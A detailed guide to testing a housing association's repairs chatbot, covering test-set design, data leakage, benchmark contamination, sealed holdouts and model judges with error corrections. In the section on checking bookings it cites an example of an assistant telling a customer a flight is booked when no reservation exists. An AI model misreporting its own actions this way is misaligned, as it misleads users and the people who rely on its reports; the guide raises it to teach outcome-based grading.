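**Cases with no single right answer.** Some messages have several good answers, and the label can list them all. Others are too vague to answer, so if a tenant writes only "it's broken again", the right response is to ask what is broken. If two documents disagree about who pays for a window, the association has found a fault in its documents and should correct them. When the experts still can't agree, the case should stay in the set with either answer accepted, because removing every disputed case would make the test easier than real use.

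**Questions to decline or hand over** are easy to leave out, because questions generated from documents always have answers in those documents. Some of the students' questions that Kucia and Gawlik left out of their search scores needed live data or the student's own details, and others were too ambiguous. The association's equivalent is "when is my plumber coming?", which the assistant can't answer unless it can look up bookings. The label should specify whether the assistant should refer the tenant or give part of the answer. GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer when official guidance covers only some of a question.

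hamel.dev suggests testing roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, to check that the system declines the right ones. The association should weight those results before including them in an overall rate. It should also add near misses, which are questions that resemble a familiar one but need a different answer. A tenant whose window was smashed by a burglar may not owe anything, unlike one who broke it moving a sofa.

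### GitHub's secret-scanning test

GitHub scans the software code it hosts for passwords and access keys that developers have published by mistake. Many of the alerts are false alarms. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how a team tested a language model meant to filter these out without hiding real leaks.

GitHub treated records of how developers had handled past alerts as clues to the correct labels, and had people review important or ambiguous cases. A dismissed alert wasn't necessarily a false alarm, since the developer might have already replaced the leaked key, accepted the risk, or just wanted to clear the alert. Treating every dismissal as a false alarm would have rewarded the model for hiding real leaks.

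Clean inputs were also a problem because they left out the surrounding code. A list of sample passwords can show whether a model recognises common formats, but in real code the string in question may sit next to more suspicious-looking strings, and the model sometimes gave a plausible explanation of the wrong one. The team kept the surrounding code in its test cases and presented it as the live system would. It also wrote artificial cases based on failures it had seen, with distracting strings nearby or context missing. It traced each error to the model, prompt, input, surrounding software, dataset or label, and changed one major thing at a time.

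The system eventually produced 95% fewer false alarms on the test data, while the share of real leaks it caught stayed within a preset limit. The post doesn't give that limit. It also doesn't mention a separate sealed set, and the team had repeatedly improved the system against its test data, so the 95% figure may be optimistic. GitHub treated the result as grounds for a live experiment, not as proof of how the system would perform in service.

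The association's tickets have the same weakness. A ticket may be marked "resolved" because staff fixed the leak or because the tenant gave up. Staff replies can also be wrong or out of date, so labellers should check them against the current documents before using them as the answer key.

### Cases that contain personal data

Tenants' messages include names, addresses, health problems and sometimes when a home will be empty. People share such details even in public. For example, staff had to remove personal information from a reader's comment on the Government Digital Service's post about its pilots.

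hamel.dev would first look for real conversations that the developer has permission to read, for example from users who agree to take part in a test. The next best option is to work with staff who already have access. After that comes editing the messages to remove personal details, with invented cases as a last resort. Automatic redaction tools miss things, so a person should check the results.

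The edits shouldn't change what the case tests. Replacing an address with a made-up one is better than deleting it, because the assistant may need an address to book a visit. Spelling mistakes should stay. The association should also ask whoever handles its data protection whether it can reuse old tickets this way, and how long it can keep them. The model runs on the association's own workstation, so the test cases can stay in the building as long as the developer doesn't use an online chatbot to redact them.

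### A one-week version

A developer working alone can build a smaller set in a week. On Monday, they describe the expected messages, get permission to use tickets, and ask tenants what they last needed to know about a repair. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before release. By Tuesday evening, the developer might have 80 questions from tenants and 120 tickets that a script picked at random from the past year. Before reading any of them, the developer uses the script to put half the questions and half the tickets in a sealed file, keeping related messages together.

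On Wednesday, the developer runs the other 100 through the assistant, reads the answers and groups the failures. On Thursday, the developer fixes the worst failures and writes the rubric. On Friday, with the build final, the developer opens the sealed file and labels its 100 cases before running them. Labelling takes most of the day at four minutes a case. If somebody from the repairs team can spare an hour, they should label 15 of the cases independently, starting with any that mention gas, water near electrics or a tenant who is unwell.

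## Keeping the test cases unseen

The developer now has a development set and a sealed file. The score on the sealed cases will be too high if those cases have influenced the build. This can happen if the developer has read closely related messages, if the base model saw the cases in training, or if the developer keeps using the sealed score to choose between builds.

### Related cases in both sets

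Suppose a tenant emails about a broken water heater, then twice more that week because nobody has come. If a script randomly assigns each email to either the development set or the sealed set, there is a 75% chance that both sets get at least one. The developer reads the development email and improves the prompt, and the assistant then answers the sealed email well too, but this doesn't show how it will handle problems the developer hasn't read about.

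Information can leak across a split in several other ways:

| Leak | Example | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | Staff copied one email into two tickets | Search both sets for shared phrases | Delete one copy |
| Same household or incident | Thirty flats report the same burst pipe | Search both sets for shared addresses and incident numbers | Split by group |
| Information from the future | Staff wrote a page about mould after the sealed messages arrived | Compare the dates of cases and documents | Split by date |
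| Answers in the input | A ticket includes the note staff added when closing it | Read what the assistant receives for some development cases | Remove anything added after the message arrived |
| Settings fitted to all the data | The developer picks a filter's cut-off score using every labelled message | List the settings calculated from messages | Calculate them from the development set alone |

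To split by group, the developer gives the same group number to all messages from one household or about one incident. If a household reported two incidents, the messages about both form a single group. A script then randomly assigns each group to one set or the other and checks that no address or incident number appears in both sets.

Which messages should be kept in the same set depends on the claim being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count related training and test samples as leakage unless the claim is about cases that are related in the same way. Future tenants will ask how to repressurise a boiler, just as past tenants did, so that question belongs in both the development and test sets. But they won't resend an email from the development set, so that email doesn't belong in the test set.

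The assistant will use the same 400 documents in service, so the development and test sets can both include questions about the same page. But if a language model wrote several questions from one page, they may be near-copies of each other and should go in the same set. If the association also wants to know how well the assistant will answer questions about pages added later, the developer should keep every question about some pages out of the development set.

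Addresses won't reveal every copied message, so the script should also run an overlap search, which cuts each sealed message into short runs of words and looks for the same runs in the development set, the prompt and the documents. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the training of an open model, gives a typical rule, which is to take about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and drop any training sample that contains at least half of them.

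Many tenants' messages are shorter than eight words, so the association needs shorter runs, but very short runs match almost everything. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small model that detects attacks, for which a rule based on runs of four characters removed 92–96% of the candidate training data before the team replaced the rule. Longer runs can also raise false alarms. In *SRPO* (2026), a search for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) flagged three phrases in a set of 500 maths problems, all of them stock wording such as "find the value of x such that". Somebody has to read the matches, and it should be a colleague so that the developer doesn't see sealed cases.

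The sealed cases should be more recent than the development cases, because the claim being tested is about future tenants. The association has several years of tickets, so it can take the sealed cases from the last twelve months, which cover every season, and the development cases from earlier years. If a developer has only one year of tickets, splitting by date would leave each set without half the seasons, so splitting at random by household would probably work better.

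A date split doesn't fully solve the problem with documents. Staff may have written the page about mould because many tenants asked about it last January. The assistant will then do well on last January's messages, but next January's tenants may ask about something that has no page yet. The cleanest test cases are messages that arrive after the developer has frozen the build.

### How much leakage matters

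Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 scientific fields and found that leakage affected at least 294 papers. They describe eight types: having no test set, preprocessing the training and test data together, using both to choose the model's inputs, duplicates, inputs that give away the answer, data from the future, related samples, and test samples that don't represent the cases of interest. When they corrected the leakage in studies that used complex machine-learning models to predict civil wars, those models did no better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

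By May 2024, the two researchers' running list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These are minimum counts from fields that somebody had checked, so they don't show what share of all research has leakage. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) found leakage in standard datasets too. Of the 128 widely used datasets of measurements over time that it audited, 41 had test sets that weren't independent of their training sets, and another 65 lacked the information needed to check for shared sources.

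Some leaks inflate test scores far more than others. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) deliberately introduced leaks into 2,047 datasets and measured the change in AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Scaling the numbers using the whole dataset, which textbooks often warn against, made almost no difference. Replacing each category with its average outcome, calculated from all the data, raised AUC by 0.021. Preprocessing therefore seems to matter mainly when it uses the outcomes. Splitting at random instead of by date raised AUC by 0.023 on average where the data changed over time, but this result comes from only 14 datasets.

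Roth worked with tables of data and left open whether the results apply to text. They still suggest that the association should focus on making sure nobody uses the sealed labels to choose a filter's cut-off. That would do more damage than making a list of common misspellings from all the messages, which is probably harmless.

Duplicates matter more if the developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples such as old tickets, because the model can then memorise them. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The questions and the training data had come from the same pool, which the team had never checked because they assumed it was only for testing. Removing those questions changed the scores of different versions of the model by 0.7 to 22.2 points, enough to change which version looks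 best. A developer can't spot this mistake in the training records because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, a score raised by leaked cases looks like a real improvement.

### Cases the base model has already seen

The association's tickets have never been public, so the base model almost certainly didn't train on them. Contamination is a bigger concern if the developer takes test cases from the internet or chooses a base model by its scores on public benchmarks.

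One way to measure contamination is to write a fresh version of a benchmark and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model, and matched the new set, GSM1k, to the original on the number of steps and the size of the answers. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems in 15 minutes, so the new set wasn't harder.

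The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on them, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models had learned some maths. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Contamination probably explains only part of the gap. Models that assigned higher probability to the original test's text tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was modest (0.36). One of the most overfitted models didn't assign the text an especially high probability, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned about the test indirectly, from a second model that graded its reasoning during training. The Llemma models showed minimal overfitting even though their training data included a few GSM8k problems.

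A more recent example comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs that OpenAI released in 2024 after engineers had checked each one. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on it:

- **Bad tests.** OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. In 59.4% of them, it found serious faults in the tests or the task description. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark.
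- **Contamination.** Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so when given only a task's identification number.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A developer choosing a base model should therefore use public scores only to make a shortlist, then compare the shortlisted models on the development set. If every model fails the same development case, that case's label may be wrong.

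### Why contamination is hard to detect

Many model makers search their own training data for overlap with test cases, but these searches miss anything reworded. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, searches for shared eight-token runs and gives more weight to rare ones, but acknowledges that this won't find paraphrased or translated questions. In the test data for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, one Russian test set had a 27.1% overlap with the training data, while an English translation of the same items had 0.07%.

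*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that paraphrased questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, got into a new model's training data, some machine-translated into German. The team tracked benchmark scores throughout that stage of training but didn't notice. Outsiders found the questions soon after release because the team had published the dataset. The team now checks which parts of each source dataset it is allowed to use and runs an overlap search before training. The first check is probably more useful, since an overlap search can miss paraphrases.

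*IronLLM* (2026) adds a search by meaning, which converts each question into a list of numbers so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. People still have to decide whether a match is a disguised copy or just another question on the same subject.

Most small models' training data isn't public, so outsiders can only test the model itself. A common method is to give it the first part of a benchmark question and see if it completes the rest word for word. Anand (2026) tried this on seven open-weight models with up to about 7 billion parameters in *How Much Is Left Matters*. The method raises false alarms when little text is left to complete. With 80% of the question supplied, 6.2% of attempts on a 2026 maths contest produced an exact match, although the contest took place after all the models were released. Many of its questions end with a predictable request such as "Find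 m+n". With 60% or less supplied, there were no such false alarms.

The method can also miss contamination. Wu and colleagues found that one maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6% of the questions in a well-known benchmark exactly. Anand tested a model that another company had made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a larger model's answers, and it completed only 2.6%. The newer model may still benefit from the original's training data, though Anand doesn't claim to have proved this. Other methods can miss contamination too. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods and found that most did little better than guessing on reasoning models contaminated in their final stage of training.

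Many small models learn partly from a larger model's output, a process called distillation, which can also raise their test scores if the larger model has seen the test questions. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained a "teacher" model on GPQA questions and then trained smaller models on its answers to unrelated requests, so searching those answers for overlap with GPQA would have found nothing. One small model's GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.3%, while the same training from a teacher that hadn't been trained on those questions left it unchanged.

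The effect was smaller when the teacher produced only sequences of numbers. The score rose to 29.8%, but it also rose to 28.3% with a clean teacher. That difference is about three questions on a test of 198, so the evidence for contamination through ordinary text is much stronger than the evidence for contamination through numbers.

Fine-tuning can also bring back the effects of old contamination. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, added five copies of two benchmarks' test questions to the early training data of models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. By the end of that training, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After fine-tuning on clean data, they were usually 2 to 4 points ahead again. Ordinary fine-tuning raised their scores only on the leaked benchmarks, not on similar ones. A developer who fine-tunes a model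 shouldn't rely on a contamination check of the original model.

A clean result from any of these methods is weak evidence, which is a good reason to follow Rudd and colleagues' advice and use private cases newer than the model. Without such cases, the developer can rewrite a public case so that the correct answer changes. A model that has memorised the original will then get it wrong.

Comparing scores on old and new cases is less useful for a small team. With 100 cases in each set and a score of about 80%, chance typically moves the difference by 5.7 points, so a drop as large as the worst one Zhang and colleagues found could easily be luck.

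Developers can also mark their own test files with a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Model makers can then remove any document containing it from their training data, but this only works if they cooperate and every copy keeps the code. More immediately, the association can search the 400 documents for the canary string in its answer key, in case somebody has saved the key there by mistake.

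### Using the same cases repeatedly

Choosing builds by their sealed scores would inflate those scores through luck, just as choosing among ten prompts inflated the development score in the earlier example. The effect grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the developer writes 20, each of which would get 80% of answers right in service, and scores them all on the same 100 cases. Chance typically moves each score by √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of 20 scores would be about 1.87 times that far above the average:

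80 + 1.87 × 4 ≈ 87.5%

(This uses a bell curve as an approximation. The exact figure is 87.2%.)

As before, the real gap would be smaller because the prompts share the same cases. If the 100 cases happen to be easy, every score goes up and the winner stays the same. Only luck that differs between prompts can change the winner. If the prompts' scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from picking the winner is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 7.5 points to about 3.7, and the winner scores about 84%.

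Roth's experiments show a similar pattern. Picking the best of 5 models by test score raised AUC by an average of 0.022 over picking a model at random. The average gain was 0.040 for the best of 10 and 0.044 for the best of 19. In datasets cut down to 100 rows, the gain from the best of 10 was about twice as large. Part of this gain is real, because some of the models were better than others. In another experiment, choosing among 11 algorithms inflated the score no more than choosing among 5, which Roth attributes to the algorithms making very similar errors.

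Reporting the best of several runs of one build has the same effect as choosing among prompts. If the assistant's answers vary from run to run, the developer should set the number of runs in advance and report their average.

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse test cases safely, called the reusable holdout. A program hides the held-out scores from the developer and compares each build's score on the development set with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, the program reports the development score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with some random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. Each answer reveals so little about the held-out cases that the scores stay accurate through many rounds.

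Adding noise to held-out scores suits organisations with thousands of held-out cases. With 300 cases, chance already moves a score by about 2 points, and the extra noise could hide the differences the developer is looking for. The method also stops working if the developer reads the held-out answers.

Recht and colleagues studied the effect of repeated use in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had been testing models on the same ImageNet photographs for years, so Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original method as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and those that did best on the old photographs tended to lose the least. If researchers had been tuning their models to quirks of the old test, the newest and best-scoring models should have lost the most. These results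 count against Roth's interpretation of the drop as evidence that repeated use had inflated the old scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder.

This shouldn't reassure the association much, because the standard ImageNet test has 50,000 photographs. Picking the best of 20 equally good models would add only about 0.3 points by luck on a test that size, compared with 7.5 points on 100 cases. The study does show that a score can fall sharply on new cases even when nobody has misused the old ones, so the association should expect some drop when real tenants start using the assistant.

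### A routine for the sealed file

The association can guard against most of these problems with a simple routine:

1. **Split once.** A script divides the cases by group and date into a development set, a sealed file and a reserve set, and the developer never redraws the split. An engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) blamed constant re-splitting for leaving a team with no valid test data.
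2. **Lock the files.** The repairs manager keeps the password to the sealed file and the reserve set. Every case includes the canary string.
3. **Freeze the build.** The developer chooses the prompt and settings using the development set, then completes the build record. Before the test, a script searches the prompt and documents for the canary string.
4. **Open the file once.** The manager unlocks it for labelling and a single test. An access log records the date, the build, who opened the file and why, and the result.
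5. **Retire the cases.** Once the developer has read the failures, the sealed cases join the development set. If the build failed, the next version faces the reserve set.

The reserve set needs to be as large as the sealed file, because the pass mark for serious failures is zero in 300 cases. Zhang and colleagues also kept some finished problems out of GSM1k, in case the rest leaked when the team sent them to companies' hosted models. The association avoids that risk as long as it tests and grades everything on its own workstation.

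Even with a reserve set, repeated attempts make it more likely that a build will pass by luck. A build that fails seriously in exactly 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of passing. If the association tests three such builds, each on fresh cases, there's about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95^3) that at least one will pass. The association should therefore decide before testing starts how many attempts to allow, perhaps two, and report all of them, since reporting only the successful one would make the result look better than it is.

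A developer working alone can ask a colleague to keep the password, or at least record each time they open the file. If they have only 100 sealed cases and none to spare for a reserve, they can start one with messages that arrive after the build is frozen. After release, the association will have about 300 new conversations a day. With tenants' permission, it can set some aside unread each month to test the next build.

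## Scoring the system's answers

When the developer runs the test cases, a grader has to decide which of the assistant's replies are acceptable. The grader can be code, a person, or a model judge, which is a language model that grades another system's answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, recommends code wherever it works, model judges where it doesn't, and people mainly to check the model judges. That makes sense for a team that runs tests all day, but the association has only 300 sealed cases, so it can have people do more of the grading.

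| Grader | Best for | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Facts with one correct form, and changes to a database | Does the reply contain the emergency number? | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Person | Final decisions, and anything that could injure someone | Could a tenant act safely on this advice? | Slow, and people disagree |
| Model judge | Large numbers of free-text answers | Does the reply agree with the document about windows? | Makes the same mistakes again and again |

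Code grades replies quickly and gives the same result every time. A script can check every digit of an emergency number, while a tired person might miss a wrong one. But the script has to ignore spaces in the number, or it will fail correct replies. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grading code rejected 96.12 when the listed answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after the company fixed this and other faults and ran the model in less restrictive software. Code can also pass bad replies. A script that checks only the digits would pass a reply that gives the right gas emergency number but tells the tenant to ring it on Monday.

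People can spot that, though they also make mistakes. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had language researchers compare 400 pairs of answers. Two of them agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs, and a third agreed so little with either that the team dropped that person's verdicts. Deciding whether one reply matches a written label should be easier than choosing the better of two. Graders shouldn't know which build produced a reply, since the developer may hope the new one wins.

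### Checking whether the repair was booked

When a test case requires the assistant to book a visit, what it says is poor evidence of what it did. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records the conversation and every tool call, from the outcome, which is the state of the system afterwards. For example, an assistant can tell a customer that a flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

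To grade outcomes, the developer connects the assistant to a copy of the booking system filled with invented tenants. Suppose the tenant in flat 12 has a dripping kitchen tap and is home only on Tuesday morning. After the conversation, a script checks that the system contains exactly one new booking, for a plumber to visit flat 12 on Tuesday morning, and that no other record has changed. The script then resets the copy, because a leftover booking could affect the next test. Some cases should end with no booking, such as when a tenant only asks how long plumbers usually take.

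This way of grading doesn't penalise the assistant for asking about the address before the tap. Anthropic warns that tests which demand an exact sequence of steps often fail agents that found a valid route the designer hadn't thought of. Some steps are required, though. In the guide's example of a customer who wants a refund, code checks that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that it stayed within a spending limit. A model judge rates how clearly the agent explained the result. The association could likewise require the tenant's agreement before any booking.

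In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none, while people found 23 separate defects. Common faults in the project included unordered items in the cart and errors at the confirmation step.

The judge model had flagged many of these faults. It recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its rubric had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and confirmations under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores anyway. The association can avoid this by giving its judge a category for each kind of failure the developer found when reading conversations, and by ensuring that a failing grade fails the case.

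### Known faults of model judges

For a free-text reply, the developer gives the judge the tenant's message, the label, the rubric and the reply, and asks for a pass or a fail. Anthropic suggests grading each quality, such as accuracy or tone, in a separate request and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. A person can then grade the replies marked "Unknown".

Leniency is the most worrying fault for the association. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judge one another's feedback. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked good because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. Newer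 models may be stricter.

Jain and colleagues rejected feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges objected. This rule reduced the largest error in their estimates of how much of a model's feedback was valid to 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. It still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback.

Judges may also favour longer answers, but the evidence is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between an answer's extra length and the judge's choice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) added harmless padding to answers and measured how much this changed the verdicts. The bias rate was 54.7% for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters and about 13% for much larger ones. The two results are compatible, since a judge can be unaffected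 by ordinary differences in length and still be influenced by padding. A developer can easily test for this by adding a polite, empty paragraph to 30 bad replies and checking whether any now pass.

If the developer shows a judge two answers and asks which is better, the order can decide the result. Awuni and colleagues showed every pair in both orders to judges from four families of open-weight models, and in 55.4% of cases the judge chose a different winner after the swap. Random variation can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time will change its choice with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge changed its choice 78.8% of the time, mostly because it kept choosing whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Grading one answer at a time against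 a label avoids the problem.

Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. A Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers just because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues compared the support each family's answers got from that family's judge with the support the same answers got from the other judges. In all four families, the family's own judge gave more support, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may partly explain this, since the judges could predict text from their own family more easily.

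Results from other studies differ on how general this family bias is. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect in any of the three families it tested. The association loses nothing by choosing a judge from a different family, so it might as well do so.

### Using a small judge on local hardware

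The association wants tenants' messages to stay on its workstation, so the judge has to run there too, which limits its size. Small judges are usually worse. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, Yang and colleagues found that a Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters chose correctly 46.3% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The 4-billion version scored 61.7%, the 32-billion version 67.8%, and the best model they tested 90.0%.

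A small judge can look reliable because it gives an answer the same score each time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, ran two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters locally through Ollama and had each score 300 answers three times. One gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the answers and the other for 92.3%, but their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine people. Both were too generous, by 23 and 10 points out of 100. The answers came from a very weak model, so the judges might do better on the repairs assistant's replies, but their consistency isn't evidence that they would.

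Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much either, because it tends to repeat its errors. Yang and colleagues' smallest judge improved from 46.3% to 48.2% with five votes instead of one. Using different judges is more informative, because their disagreements show a developer which responses to check. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three open-weight judges with 4 to 27 billion parameters gave unanimous verdicts on only about 22% of responses. The association could send split verdicts to a person, but at that rate the person would have to read most of the replies.

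The judge can be larger than the assistant because tenants don't have to wait while it grades. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 16 gigabytes and could grade 200 replies overnight. Public rankings are not enough to choose a judge, since a model's rank can vary widely between benchmarks. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 judges on one benchmark and second from last on another. They recommend reporting Cohen's kappa rather than raw agreement, because 85% agreement on the first of those benchmarks corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. The association should measure kappa on its own tenants' messages.

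### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Suppose the judge passes 180 of the 200 answers in the development set, or 90%. The lower end of the Wilson interval is just above 85%, so the build looks ready for the sealed test. To check the judge, people grade answers from earlier builds until they have 100 good ones and 40 bad ones. The judge passes 98 of the good answers and half of the bad ones.

Let θ be the true share of good answers, t the share of good answers that the judge passes, and f the share of bad answers that it passes. The judge's overall pass rate, p, is made up of good answers that it passes and bad answers that it passes:

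p = tθ + f(1 − θ)

Rearranging gives p − f = (t − f)θ, so:

θ = (p − f) / (t − f) = (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50) ≈ 83.3%

The share of good answers, 83.3%, is below the 85% pass mark. As a check, 83.3% of 200 answers is about 167 good ones, which leaves 33 bad ones. The judge would pass about 163 of the good answers and 17 of the bad ones, for a total of 180.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The formula requires a judge that passes good answers more often than bad ones. If t and f were equal, the pass rate would not depend on quality, and the formula would divide by zero.

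The judge's errors also make improvements look smaller. Since t − f is 0.48, a new build with 10 percentage points more good answers would raise the judge's pass rate by only 4.8 points. A developer who relied on the raw scores could easily dismiss a useful change as noise.

The corrected rate is much less certain than the raw one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance, where n is the number of answers that the judge graded and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers that people used to check it:

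Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)²

The raw pass rate has a 95% margin of about 4.2 points either way. Dividing by 0.48 widens the margin to 8.7 points, but this treats t and f as exact, and they are estimates from only 100 and 40 answers. If the judge really passes 40% of bad answers, the corrected rate is 86.2%, and if it passes 60%, the rate is 78.9%. Including the uncertainty in t and f widens the margin to 11.3 points, giving an interval of about 72% to 95%. An adjusted formula that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples gives 71% to 95%.

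The correction is smaller when the judge is more accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers made similar points. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which makes the divisor 0.84 instead of 0.48. To get an interval without the variance formula, the team recalculated the result 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates.

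The association would do better to have people grade the current build than to correct its judge's scores. If people graded 140 randomly chosen answers, the same number they needed to check the judge, the margin would be about 6.2 points. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the uncertainty in t and f alone would leave the corrected score with a margin of 7.2 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, a large collection of people's preferences between models' answers, and none beat using the human labels directly, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

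### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses human labels only to learn the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses them as direct evidence about the build. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the judge grades all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a simple form of the estimate:

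estimate = people's pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people grade 50 of the 200 answers and accept 42, or 84%. The judge passes 46 of the same 50 (92%) but 90% of all 200. This suggests the sample contains slightly better answers than the full set, so the estimate should be a little lower than 84%. With λ = 1, it drops by the full 2 points to 82%, and with λ = 0.5, it drops by 1 point to 83%. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge. A refined version called PPI++ uses the data to choose the λ that should give the narrowest interval, so with enough labels a poor judge does little harm.

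The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. With N_lab human labels among N answers, the estimate is about as precise as one from this many human labels alone:

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

For a judge that passes 98% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, ρ² is about 0.36 when 83.3% of answers are good. The 50 labels then give about as much information as 68 would without the judge. Saving people from grading 18 answers barely justifies the work of setting up a judge. The method is more useful when there are thousands of answers and the judge is more accurate.

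Prediction-powered inference needs labels for a random sample of the new build's answers. If the developer reuses labels from an earlier build that had more bad answers, the estimate can be biased, as Lee and colleagues showed in simulations. The error-rate correction still works with those older labels, but only if the judge is as good at spotting the new build's mistakes as the old one's. The judge may be worse at this, because the developer will have fixed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones, so fresh labels from the new build are safer.

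### Why high agreement isn't enough

Many researchers check an LLM judge against a few human labels, find good agreement, and then run statistical tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how this can go wrong and presents evalstats, a free Python package that applies prediction-powered inference to common tests.

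Arawjo ran about 3.7 million simulated tests on groups with no real difference, varying the judge's bias and noise, the sample size and the number of human labels. A valid test should report a difference about 5% of the time by chance. The corrected tests stayed near that rate, while tests on raw judge scores often reported differences that didn't exist.

For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, these false findings were most common when agreement between judge and human scores was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail grades, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false findings about 37% of the time.

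Agreement scores can stay high even when a judge slightly favours one group. When the judge also has little random error, a statistical test is more likely to show that small bias as a significant difference. If the association's judge scores long replies higher and the new build writes longer ones, the new build may appear significantly better even though tenants would see no difference.

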